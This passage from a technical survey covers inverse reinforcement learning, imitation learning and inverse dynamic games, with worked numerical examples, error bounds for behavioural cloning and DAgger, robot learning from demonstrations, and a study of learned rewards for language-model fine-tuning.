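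Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the correction. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it acts, and leaves out the randomness of the world. Maximising it gives a recursion that Gleave and Toyer write as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

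P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where the first sum runs over next states and the second over actions. This is ordinary dynamic programming with a soft maximum in place of the maximum. The average over next states now comes before the exponential, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 against 1 for the safe route, and its predicted probability is about 10⁻²². With deterministic dynamics, the recursion gives back the 2008 formula. The training loop stays the same, and the reward no longer has to be a weighted sum of features: a neural network can represent it, although the feature-matching justification then lapses.

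### The same model in economics

Economists had derived this recursion more than twenty years earlier. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, studied the maintenance manager of a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, who decided each month whether to replace a bus's engine. Rust wanted to infer how the manager weighed the cost of replacement against the rising cost of running an old engine. The manager did not always make the same decision for buses with the same mileage, so a strictly rational model based on mileage alone could not fit the records.

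Rust's explanation was that the manager knew things about each bus that the data did not show, so his model adds to each action's payoff a term that only the manager sees. If these terms are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the probability of each action is exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and V is the same log-sum of exponentials, up to a constant. Because mileage grows randomly, Rust's recursion averages over next states, as the causal-entropy version does. His estimation procedure has two nested loops, like bilevel search, but the outer loop raises the likelihood.

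In Ziebart and colleagues' derivation, an agent that takes route B may be making a mistake, whereas in Rust's it may know that route A is blocked that day. Both derivations give the same formula and the same estimate of 1.10, so we cannot tell from the record alone whether the agent made an error or had private information.

Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, showed how to avoid re-solving the decision problem for every set of parameters. In the exponential model, the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities, and the analyst can estimate those probabilities from how often people choose each action. For the two routes, ln 0.75 − ln 0.25 is again 1.10. Game theorists apply the same noisy choice rule to every player in the quantal response equilibrium.

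### Keeping more than one reward

The methods so far return a single answer. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward:

P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) P(R)

Here P(R) is what the analyst believed about the reward before seeing the behavior. As Arora and Doshi explain, the likelihood usually comes from the turn-by-turn choice model. Suppose the analyst considers only two possible values for the difference in reward between routes A and B, 0 and 1.10, and thinks them equally likely. After four trips, three of them by A, the probability of 1.10 is 63%. After forty trips in the same proportion, it is over 99%. A single best estimate would be 1.10 in both cases and wouldn't show how much uncertainty remains after only four trips. The drawback of the method is that the analyst must solve the decision problem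 again for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated the method only in fairly simple environments.

Both the Bayesian and the maximum-entropy methods depend on the exponential choice model. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not use it. They need only an upper limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with an optimal agent, and they keep every reward consistent with that limit. In the route example, let the rewards be non-negative and sum to 1, and let the limit be 0.15. If A is better, the agent loses the difference on a quarter of the trips, so the difference is at most 0.6. If B is better, the agent loses it on three quarters of the trips, so the difference is at most 0.2. This allows for an agent that usually takes the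 worse route, whereas the maximum-entropy estimate always assigns a higher reward to the route taken more often.

Kim and colleagues prove that this can matter even with good data. They construct cases in which the demonstrations come arbitrarily close to determining suitable rewards, yet a maximum-entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount. However, their own guarantees depend on someone declaring the limits correctly.

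### Learning without a model of the dynamics

Each training step computes what the agent would do under the current reward, which requires knowing the transition probabilities and solving the full decision problem. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers found ways to replace this calculation with samples, which made it possible to learn rewards for simulated robots with continuous movements. Gleave and Toyer describe the two main methods.

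Guided cost learning, by Finn and colleagues (2016), draws trajectories from a policy that is easy to sample. It weights each trajectory by exp(reward) divided by its probability under that policy, so the weighted average approximates the expected features. The estimate is poor when the policy rarely produces high-reward trajectories, so the algorithm keeps improving the policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning on the current reward.

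Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, by Fu and colleagues (2018), trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The classifier has a special form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

where π is the learner's policy and f is a learned function. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π, the learned function plus a bonus for randomness. For the two routes, a learner that starts at 50:50 receives 0.41 for A and −0.69 for B, and so shifts towards A. When it reaches 75:25 the best classifier can only guess, and f is ln 0.75 for A and ln 0.25 for B. The difference is 1.10 once more. In longer tasks, f also absorbs the value of later states, so Fu and colleagues added a term to separate the reward from it. Their main results require deterministic dynamics.

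These methods can succeed on standard tests without finding a good reward. Gleave and Toyer point to a simulated hopping robot whose trial ends when it falls. A constant positive reward for every step before the fall is enough to produce competent-looking hopping, without any learning from demonstrations. They recommend trials of fixed length, which remove this shortcut.

### Where inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning coincide

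The two are the same problem when they assume the same dynamics, the same form of objective and the same kind of imperfection in the agent. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, treat the names as synonyms and connect the methods as well. They apply the maximum-entropy model to continuous systems with known deterministic dynamics, where summing over all paths is impractical. Instead, they approximate the total reward near each demonstration by its slope g and curvature H with respect to the actions. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood becomes

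½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |−H|

Near a peak H is negative, so the first term is largest when the slope is zero. Residual methods use this same optimality condition. The second term is larger for rewards that make the peak steeper.

The earlier example of the machine operator shows what the second term contributes. At an error of x = 4, the operator now actually applies −1 once and −3 once, and the cost is a(x + u)² + bu². The residual method gave a ratio a/b of 0.6. The residual equals the distance from the best correction multiplied by the sum of the weights, so a smaller a can reduce it even if the prediction gets worse. Under the maximum-entropy model, the corrections follow a normal distribution with mean −4a/(a + b) and variance 1/(2(a + b)). The recorded mean of −2 and variance of 1 give a = b = 0.25, so the ratio is now 1. The operator's inconsistency also determines the scale of the weights,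 which could not be inferred from optimal behaviour.

Levine and Koltun's method considers only small changes to a demonstration, so it can learn from a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods compare the demonstration with all other routes, so they would have to find a reward that explains the bad choice. However, Levine and Koltun's method cannot learn anything from the routes the driver rejected.

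The remaining differences are mostly habits. Control researchers tend to assume that the agent is optimal and the measurements are imperfect, and they want to recover the cost itself. Machine-learning researchers tend to assume that the records are accurate and the agent is imperfect, and they often judge a reward by the policy it produces. There are many exceptions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2009) presented their taxi model again as inverse optimal control in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2019) also treated expert trajectories as random samples with probability proportional to exp(−cost), and tested the approach on autonomous driving, in *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control*.

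### Rewards for language models

Recent work applies inverse reinforcement learning to language models. The state is the text so far, an action adds the next token (a word or part of one), and the new state is the longer text, so the dynamics are known and deterministic. The usual way to learn from demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce example answers. *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for reasoning, argues for recovering a reward as well, because developers can combine it with other rewards when they train the model further.

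In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) tested whether a reward learned from demonstrations adds anything to fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. They collected 4,000 answers to user prompts, half written for adults and half for children. For each audience, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish these answers from those of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, using eight features: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and length. The logarithm of the classifier's output served as the reward. They then trained the model on this reward, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, and regularly refitted the classifier to the model's new answers.

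A separate language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on 400 new prompts per audience. Excluding ties, the fine-tuned model won 79.0% of comparisons, and the model trained on the learned reward after fine-tuning won 85.8%. Replacing the learned reward with the plain average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores reduced the latter figure to 73.8%, so the benefit did not come just from raising those two scores. Training on the learned reward without fine-tuning first gave a win rate of only 72.1%, so the learned reward was not a substitute for fine-tuning.

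Refitting the classifier was essential when length was among the features. The first classifier had learned to score longer answers as more like the demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues kept it fixed, the fine-tuned model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens on average, well above the demonstrations' average of 532, and its win rate was only 58.1%. By then the classifier usually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's. With refitting, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

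The gains varied with the model. With Gemma 3-4B, the learned reward raised the win rate after fine-tuning from 50.1% to 61.8%, but the plain average of the two scores did better, at 75.9%. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1. A single language model judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's bias toward certain styles. In the runs that started from fine-tuned models, the overall distance between the model's features and the expert's increased, so the best model did not succeed by matching the demonstrations more closely.

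## When is it enough to copy a demonstrator?

When Wiliński and colleagues trained Qwen, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the demonstrations, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. Behavioural cloning is supervised learning in which the model learns to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. It needs no reward, model of the dynamics or reinforcement learning, so inferring an objective is worth the extra work only where copying does not work well enough.

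### How small errors grow

Supervised learning assumes that the cases a model handles in use will be like those in training. A cloned policy breaks this assumption, because its actions determine which states come next. Suppose every demonstration shows a car in the middle of the road. If the copy drifts towards the edge, it reaches states the demonstrator never visited, so the data contain no example of how to steer back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong as well.

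Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the copy picks a different action from the expert in the states that the expert visits. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

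With an error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of up to 10. One factor of T counts the steps at which a mistake can occur, and the other counts the steps over which a single mistake can keep adding cost.

A car on a mountain road comes close to this worst case. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving the road at each step, can never get back, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step off the road. The expected extra cost is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200, so doubling the length of the journey nearly quadruples the extra cost.

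Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing data. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), has four steps:

1. Record the expert and fit a policy to the records.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
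4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, fit a new policy and return to step 2.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies has an extra cost of at most uTε, plus a term that does not grow with T. ε is the error rate in states that the learner reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover at once, u is about 1, and the same numbers give uTε ≈ 0.1 instead of 10. On the mountain road, where nobody can recover, u can be as high as 100 and the advantage disappears. ε may also differ between the two methods, since DAgger's policy has to be accurate in a wider range of states.

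DAgger did better than earlier methods in tests on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. Its main drawback is that the expert has to label many states. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a variant, HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over only when it struggles.

### When cloning avoids the quadratic growth

The T² bound does not depend on how the errors are spread across runs of the task. An error rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps means one error per ten runs on average. The extra loss in any run is at most 100. If every error falls in a different run, 10% of runs contain one, so the expected loss is at most 10. If the errors cluster in runs that go wrong at every step, only 0.1% of runs are affected, and the expected loss is at most 0.1.

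Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, therefore analysed the share of runs that contain any error at all. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which means choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest total log-probability, as developers do when they train language models. Suppose the expert never acts at random and the learner picks from a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's. With n demonstrated runs, the extra cost is then at most

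8T log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the set of policies stays the same size as the task gets longer, which is typical when one policy handles every step, doubling T doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

The proof uses the fact that the copy and the expert visit the same states until they first disagree. The share of runs with a disagreement is therefore the same whether counted over the expert's runs or the copy's, and the unfamiliar states that follow a mistake do not affect it. Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, no method of querying the expert improves on this bound for every set of policies.

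They tested the theory by varying the length of several tasks, rescaling the total reward so that longer tasks were not worth more. The loss did not grow with length for a simulated walking robot or the Atari game BeamRider, but it did when the task was to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy.

The quadratic growth can return when the assumptions fail. A learner that fits a separate policy for each time step has more to learn as the task gets longer, and here DAgger can still do better than cloning. If the expert acts at random, the number of demonstrations that both cloning and DAgger need can grow with T². If no available policy matches the expert, as when a small model has to copy a large one, the remaining error at each step can again be multiplied by T². *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction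 Barrier* (2025) proves that a learner could in principle avoid this amplification, but that efficient algorithms can reduce it only up to a limit.

An expert can also be hard to copy in ways that don't affect performance. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes by some complicated habit, which a clone has to learn even though either lane would do. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that doesn't have to reproduce such choices. It queries the expert for actions in the learner's own states, and looks for a policy that does about as well as the expert under every value function in a given set. The set must contain the expert's true value function, but the learner doesn't need to be able to represent the expert's policy.

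In simulated control tasks, this algorithm beat both cloning and DAgger, and its gains were largest when the learner's neural network was much smaller than the expert's. Viano and colleagues also proved that recorded demonstrations alone cannot, in general, provide the same benefit. The value of the expert's corrections may therefore depend less on the length of the task than Ross and colleagues' bounds suggest, and more on how much of the expert's behaviour the learner has to reproduce.

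### Actions on a continuous scale

A copy will almost never reproduce a steering angle exactly, so every run contains errors and counting the runs that contain one doesn't help. The loss depends on whether small errors die out or grow. A deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches 13.8 after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a stable system, where disturbances normally fade. In their construction, the learner faces one of two systems and has too little data to tell which. Each system has its own expert, whose corrections stabilise that system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the recorded actions. Any smooth, deterministic policy that copies the expert well therefore destabilises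 one of the systems. The result also applies to inverse reinforcement learning if the learner has only the recordings and cannot experiment.

This is a worst case, and the simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, showed no such growth. Simchowitz and colleagues found several ways to avoid the problem when the system itself is stable. These include using demonstrations that cover a wider spread of states and having the policy commit to a short sequence of actions at a time, called action chunking.

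Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly all large robot policies now use action chunking, which means predicting and executing several actions at a time. They studied why it helps, using 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. People's actions were easier to predict from the camera image ten steps earlier than from the current one. A policy that chose one action at a time from an old image did at least as well on these tasks as one that executed chunks. On other tasks, chunking had a further benefit. A policy trained on chunks learns to predict each action from images of several different ages, so it behaves like a group of models and is more robust.

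### Matching how often the demonstrator does what

A learner that can practise in the environment, but cannot consult the expert, has another option. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, train it to visit each combination of state and action as often as the expert does. They describe a policy π by its discounted frequencies:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

where the sum runs over time steps t. A policy that drifts off the road has the wrong frequencies even if it behaves perfectly on the road, so this comparison penalises the errors that cloning overlooks.

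Ho and Ermon showed how this relates to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the reward weights are the multipliers on constraints that require the policy to match the expert's average features. If every state-action pair has its own constraint, so that ρ must equal the expert's frequencies ρ_E everywhere, the multipliers form a complete cost function, with one cost for each pair. Inverse reinforcement learning finds these costs, and reinforcement learning on them recovers the policy that matches the frequencies. Finding the costs and matching the frequencies are dual optimisation problems.

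In practice the analyst also penalises complicated cost functions with some convex function ψ. Finding the cost and then the best policy for it is equivalent to choosing the π that minimises

ψ*(ρ − ρ_E) − H(π)

where H is the causal entropy and ψ*, the convex conjugate of ψ, measures the mismatch in frequencies. With no penalty, the match has to be exact. That would be a mistake with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state-action pair that happens to be missing from the records. Ho and Ermon chose a ψ for which the mismatch becomes a standard distance between distributions, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a classifier can estimate it.

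The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first trains the classifier to estimate D(s, a), the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner rather than the expert. It then improves the policy by reinforcement learning, with log D as the cost. In the earlier example, the expert takes route A three-quarters of the time. If the learner starts at 50:50, the best classifier gives D = 0.4 for A and 0.67 for B. Route A has the lower cost (−0.92, compared with −0.41 for B), so the learner shifts towards it. Once the learner reaches 75:25, D is 0.5 for both routes and the costs are equal.

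The final costs therefore favor neither route, and a new learner trained on them would learn nothing. Ho and Ermon's method produces a policy but no reusable reward. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, with its special form of classifier, retains the difference of 1.10 between the routes.

The method copied behaviour well. On nine simulated control tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with few demonstrations. On the hardest task, in which a humanoid had to learn to move, it matched the expert, while cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, reaching for a target. But the learner needed about as much practice as the expert had needed to learn the task from the true reward.

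### Does an objective transfer better?

The machine operator from the start of the report provides a severe test. The operator minimised (x + u)² + u² and answered an error of x = 4 with u = −2. Now someone reverses the controls, so that a correction u leaves an error of x − u. The cost becomes

(x − u)² + u²

The copied rule still gives u = −2, which raises the error to 6 and the cost to 40. Doing nothing would give a cost of 16. Minimising the inferred cost again means solving −2(x − u) + 2u = 0, which gives u = x/2 = 2 and a cost of 8.

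This success depends on knowing the new dynamics. A planner with the right cost but the old dynamics would choose −2 and also have a cost of 40. Success also depends on the objective, although a moderate error in the weights does little harm. For example, the residual method's biased estimate of q = 0.6 leads to u = 1.5 and a true cost of 8.5.

An inferred objective of the wrong form can do as badly as the copied rule. The cost (u + x/2)² fits the operator's record perfectly, because u = −2 makes it zero. But it only restates what the operator did, so minimising it after the reversal gives −2 again. The objective must not only fit the record but also express what the operator wanted from the machine, separately from the actions that used to achieve it.

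Copying can also recover with new data, since a clone could learn the rule u = x/2 from a few demonstrations on the reversed machine. An inferred objective is most useful when such demonstrations are hard to get but the new dynamics are easy to find out. Here, a single trial in which u = −2 raised the error to 6 would be enough to identify the new dynamics.

### Robots trained on demonstrations

Robotics has become the largest test of copying outside language. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the current approach to RT-2, a model that Google announced in July 2023. Google took a language model that could also process images and trained it to produce robot actions directly. Researchers call its successors vision-language-action models and train them mostly by cloning the behavior of people who operate robots remotely.

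In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence show how much a robot can learn by copying and where rewards are useful. They first trained a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, they fine-tuned the model on demonstrations of that task, then let the robot practise while people stepped in to correct some of its mistakes. The reward was −1 for every step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large penalty at the end of a failed one.

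A second model learned to predict the total reward still to come, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. Suppose it predicts 60 more steps, and ten steps later it predicts 40 rather than 50. The robot has saved ten steps, so its actions in between have an advantage of +10. Amin and colleagues labelled an action "positive" if its advantage exceeded a threshold and "negative" otherwise, then trained the policy on all the actions with the label as an extra input. When they ran the policy, they set the label to "positive". They always labelled human corrections as positive, but relied on them mainly to fix large mistakes, because even expert operators intervened inconsistently and could not improve finer points such as speed.

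This training more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

Cloning supplied the basic skills here, and the reward made them faster and more reliable. The reward came from people judging whether each attempt had succeeded, not from inverse reinforcement learning. When a task has a clear end, such as a folded shirt, judging success is much easier than inferring an objective from demonstrations.

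Later work follows the same pattern. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a policy cloned from 40 to 200 demonstrations per task averaged a 43.4% success rate on four real-robot tasks. Reinforcement learning, with feedback from a model that predicts what the robot will see, raised this to 75.1%. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a policy that improves without new expert demonstrations, using the pooled outcomes of attempts by 96 robots.

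Large cloned policies can also transfer to new conditions without an explicit objective. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company of that name reports that a newer model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. Its training data showed how the industrial arms move in other tasks, but included no examples of them folding.

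## What changes when the other agents are optimising too?

The methods described so far treat everything outside the demonstrator as part of fixed dynamics. A second agent with its own objective doesn't fit this assumption, because its actions depend on what it expects the first agent to do. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014) likewise points out that the state transitions remain unknown if an analyst leaves out the actions of another adaptive agent.

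### Two operators and one error

Suppose two operators now share the drifting machine. They apply their corrections at the same time, so the error becomes x + u₁ + u₂, and operator i minimises

qᵢ(x + u₁ + u₂)² + uᵢ²

Both dislike leftover error, but each cares only about its own effort. Setting the derivative with respect to uᵢ to zero gives

qᵢ(x + u₁ + u₂) + uᵢ = 0

If e is the leftover error, then uᵢ = −qᵢe, so e = x/(1 + q₁ + q₂). With x = 4, q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 2, the leftover error is 1, the corrections are u₁ = −1 and u₂ = −2, and the costs are 2 and 6. Neither operator can lower its own cost by changing only its own correction, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

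An analyst who treats each operator as if it were alone uses the one-operator condition, q(x + u) + u = 0. This gives 3q − 1 = 0 for operator 1, so q = 1/3, and 2q − 2 = 0 for operator 2, so q = 1. Both estimates are too low because the analyst ignores the other operator's correction. For example, the analyst assumes operator 1 accepted an error of 3, when it was relying on operator 2 to remove another 2. The estimates also fail to reproduce the recorded actions, since two operators with weights of 1/3 and 1 would apply −0.57 and −1.71. If operator 2 were absent, the analyst would expect operator 1 to keep applying −1, but it would apply −2.

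The correct analysis takes the other operator's observed action as given. For operator 1 the condition is q(4 − 1 − 2) − 1 = 0, so q = 1, and for operator 2 it is q(4 − 1 − 2) − 2 = 0, so q = 2. The analyst doesn't have to solve the game, because the other operator's action is already in the record. In simulations of two and three agents avoiding collisions, Mehr and colleagues similarly estimated the agents' costs more accurately with a model of the interaction than with standard single-agent methods.

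### Selfish players or a team?

Now suppose that the operators are a team who jointly minimise a single cost:

(x + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂²/2

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives u₁ = −e and u₂ = −2e, the same equations as before. The team therefore applies −1 and −2 when x = 4, and matches the selfish operators at every other value of x too. No number of recordings of this task can show whether operator 2 works harder because it dislikes error more or because the team's objective penalises operator 2's effort less.

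The two explanations agree because, when one operator moves alone, the change in team cost is proportional to the change in that operator's own cost. If operator 1 moves from −1 to −2, its own cost rises by 2, from 2 to 4, and the team cost also rises by 2, from 4 to 6. If operator 2 instead moves from −2 to −3, its own cost rises by 3 and the team cost by 1.5. This ratio of one half is the same for every change operator 2 could make, so it doesn't affect which correction is best.

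A game with such a shared function is a potential game, a class that Monderer and Shapley defined in 1996, and the function is its potential. For any positive weights, the potential of the operators' game is

e² + u₁²/q₁ + u₂²/q₂

An analyst can then treat the players as one agent that chooses all the actions and apply any single-agent method to the shared function. In the example, this gives weights in the ratio 1 : 1 : 1/2 for the error and the two efforts, which is enough to predict the pair's behaviour.

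Sandholm (2009), in *Decompositions and Potentials for Normal Form Games*, gives a test for games in which everyone chooses once. The test splits each player's payoff into parts according to which players' choices affect them. The game has a potential exactly when, for each part, all the players whose choices affect it have the same payoff. The operators' game passes once we divide each operator's cost by that operator's qᵢ, because the part that depends on both choices is then e² for both operators, and each effort term depends on only one operator's choice. A game can pass even if the players want different things. For example, if operator 2 preferred to leave an error of 1 instead of 0, adding −2u₂ to the potential would account for it.

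Players with directly opposed interests may have no shared cost that falls whenever one of them gains by switching. Suppose a guard and an intruder each choose one of two doors, and the guard wants to be at the same door as the intruder, who wants to be at a different one. If both start at the left door, the intruder gains by switching to the right. Then the guard gains by following, the intruder gains by switching back, and the guard gains by following again, which returns both to where they started. A shared cost would have to fall at each of the four steps and yet end at its original value, which is impossible. Most games contain some conflict of this kind or players who weigh their effects on each other differently, so they have no potential and the analyst has to infer a separate objective for each player.

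### Leaders, agreements and signals

The calculation that recovered 1 and 2 assumed the operators chose simultaneously and independently. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) commits to an action first, and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. *Inverse Dynamic Game Methods for Identification of Cooperative System Behavior*, Inga Charaja's 2020 doctoral thesis, gives the example of a market with a dominant company.

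If operator 1 moves first and operator 2 sees the result, operator 2 will remove two thirds of the remaining error, leaving (4 + u₁)/3. Operator 1 therefore minimises (4 + u₁)²/9 + u₁², which gives u₁ = −0.4, and operator 2 follows with −2.4. By committing to do little, operator 1 shifts work onto operator 2. In a team, the first mover would still apply −1, because the team gains nothing from shifting the work. Letting operator 1 move first, in full view of operator 2, would therefore reveal whether they are a team.

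Moving first is not always an advantage. Inga Charaja cites a result for continuous-time games in which each player's running cost depends only on the state and its own control, and the controls enter the dynamics linearly. In these games, the Stackelberg solution coincides with the feedback Nash equilibrium, if one exists, because a player's best action at any moment depends on the state and not on the other player's current action.

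Players who can make agreements may instead reach a Pareto efficient solution, in which no player's cost can fall without another's rising. Minimising a weighted sum of the players' costs, with positive weights, always gives such a solution. If the operators agree to count operator 1's cost twice and operator 2's once, they apply −1.14 and −2.29. Both are better off than in the Nash equilibrium, where each does too little because it ignores how its effort benefits the other.

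The table shows what an analyst would infer from each record by assuming a simultaneous Nash equilibrium. The true weights are 1 and 2 throughout.

| How the operators play | Corrections | Their costs | Inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, simultaneous | −1 and −2 | 2 and 6 | 1 and 2 |
| Stackelberg, operator 1 leads | −0.4 and −2.4 | 1.6 and 8.64 | 0.33 and 2 |
| Cooperative, operator 1's cost counted twice | −1.14 and −2.29 | 1.63 and 5.88 | 2 and 4 |

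The analyst mistakes the leader's strategic position for indifference to error, and cooperation for a stronger dislike of error. The confusion can also arise in the other direction, because the original record of −1 and −2 also fits cooperating operators whose own weights are only 0.5 and 1. Counting the first operator's cost twice produces the team cost up to scale. The distinction matters to someone who wants to improve the operators' situation, because selfish operators would both benefit from an agreement, while cooperating operators already have one.

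*Inverse Dynamic Games Based on Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Inga, Bischoff and colleagues, 2019) develops separate estimation methods for Pareto efficient solutions and for two kinds of Nash equilibrium. The analyst has to know which solution applies before choosing a method.

Players can also coordinate through a signal. The earlier example of two drivers at a ramp had two equilibria, each with one driver going and the other giving way. If a traffic light picks one driver at random to go, the driver with the red light expects the other to go, and the driver with the green light expects the other to wait, so both do best to obey. This is a correlated equilibrium, in which a signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by disobeying, given what their recommendation implies about what the others will do.

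When two drivers obey a traffic light, each might go half the time without ever colliding. If they chose independently at those rates, both would go at once on a quarter of occasions. An analyst who cannot see the light and assumes independence will therefore misinterpret their behaviour. Mehr and colleagues assume that players act independently given the current state, and contrast this with earlier work on correlated actions. Their assumption is reasonable for drivers who can respond only to each other's positions, but players who share a signal, a convention or a conversation missing from the data are better modelled with correlated actions.

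### Plans and reactions

When players act repeatedly, the analyst must also decide what each player knows as the game proceeds. Under an open-loop information structure, a player sees only the starting state and commits to a whole sequence of actions. Under a feedback structure, a player sees the current state at every moment and chooses a rule for responding to it. The choice of structure usually changes the trajectory in a game, but it hardly matters for a single agent with exact dynamics, whose best plan and best rule produce the same trajectory.

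Inga Charaja works through a case in which two players control an error that also shrinks by itself:

dx/dt = −x + u₁ + u₂

Each player minimises half the integral of x² + uᵢ². In the open-loop Nash equilibrium, each player's correction is 0.366 times the current error. In the feedback equilibrium it is 0.333 times the error. A feedback player knows that if it reduces the error now, the other player will see a smaller error and do less later, so its own effort is worth less to it. Starting from x = 2, each player's cost is 0.655 with open-loop plans and 0.667 with feedback, so observing the error as it changes leaves both players slightly worse off here. If they cooperate with equal weights, each player's cost is 0.618.

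Now give x² an unknown weight q, the same for both players, and suppose the record shows each of them applying −kx with k = 1/3. The inferred weight depends on the assumed way of playing:

| Assumption | Formula | Inferred q |
|---|---|---|
| Each player is alone | k(k + 2) | 0.78 |
| Open-loop Nash equilibrium | 2k(1 + k) | 0.89 |
| Feedback Nash equilibrium | k(2 + 3k) | 1.00 |
| Cooperation with equal weights | k(1 + k) | 0.44 |

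All four assumptions fit the corrections, but assuming that each player is alone wrongly predicts how fast the error shrinks. The open-loop game also has a potential, half the integral of qx² + u₁² + u₂², so treating the players as a team with this cost also gives a weight of 0.89. If the players actually use feedback, treating them as a team gives the wrong weight.

Confusing the two information structures can do more damage than this. *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations* (Li, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which one player wants to bring a second player to the origin, and the second wants to catch the first. In a small version that illustrates the problem, a guide stands at 4 on a line and a chaser at 8. The guide moves first, then the chaser moves halfway to the guide's new position. The guide's cost is the square of the chaser's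 final position plus the square of its own move, u.

If the chaser reacts to what it sees, it ends at 6 + u/2, and the guide's best move is −2.4. This brings the chaser to 4.8 and lowers the guide's cost from 36 to 28.8. If the chaser had committed to a plan in advance, the guide could not influence it and would stay where it was.

An analyst who assumes open-loop plans cannot explain the guide's move by its interest in the chaser, however much weight that interest gets, and so has to find another motive. A wish to be near the origin, with a weight of 1.5 on the guide's own squared position, fits the move exactly. But a guide with that objective would still walk towards the origin if the chaser left, whereas the real guide would stand still.

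Feedback strategies suit drivers who keep watching one another. A feedback equilibrium also has to remain an equilibrium from every later state, including those that only an accident could produce, whereas an open-loop plan takes no account of accidents. In *Online and Offline Learning of Player Objectives from Partial Observations*, Peters, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2023) use the open-loop model and say that it fits players who cannot see what is coming because something blocks their view, or who ignore that they will learn more later. An open-loop equilibrium is also much easier to compute. Players who make a new open-loop plan every moment do respond to surprises, but they still ignore how their actions will change the other players' plans.

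Without disturbances, a player following a fixed plan can look the same as one who is reacting. A push halfway through would help to tell them apart, because a player with a fixed plan would carry on as before.

### Where early methods fit

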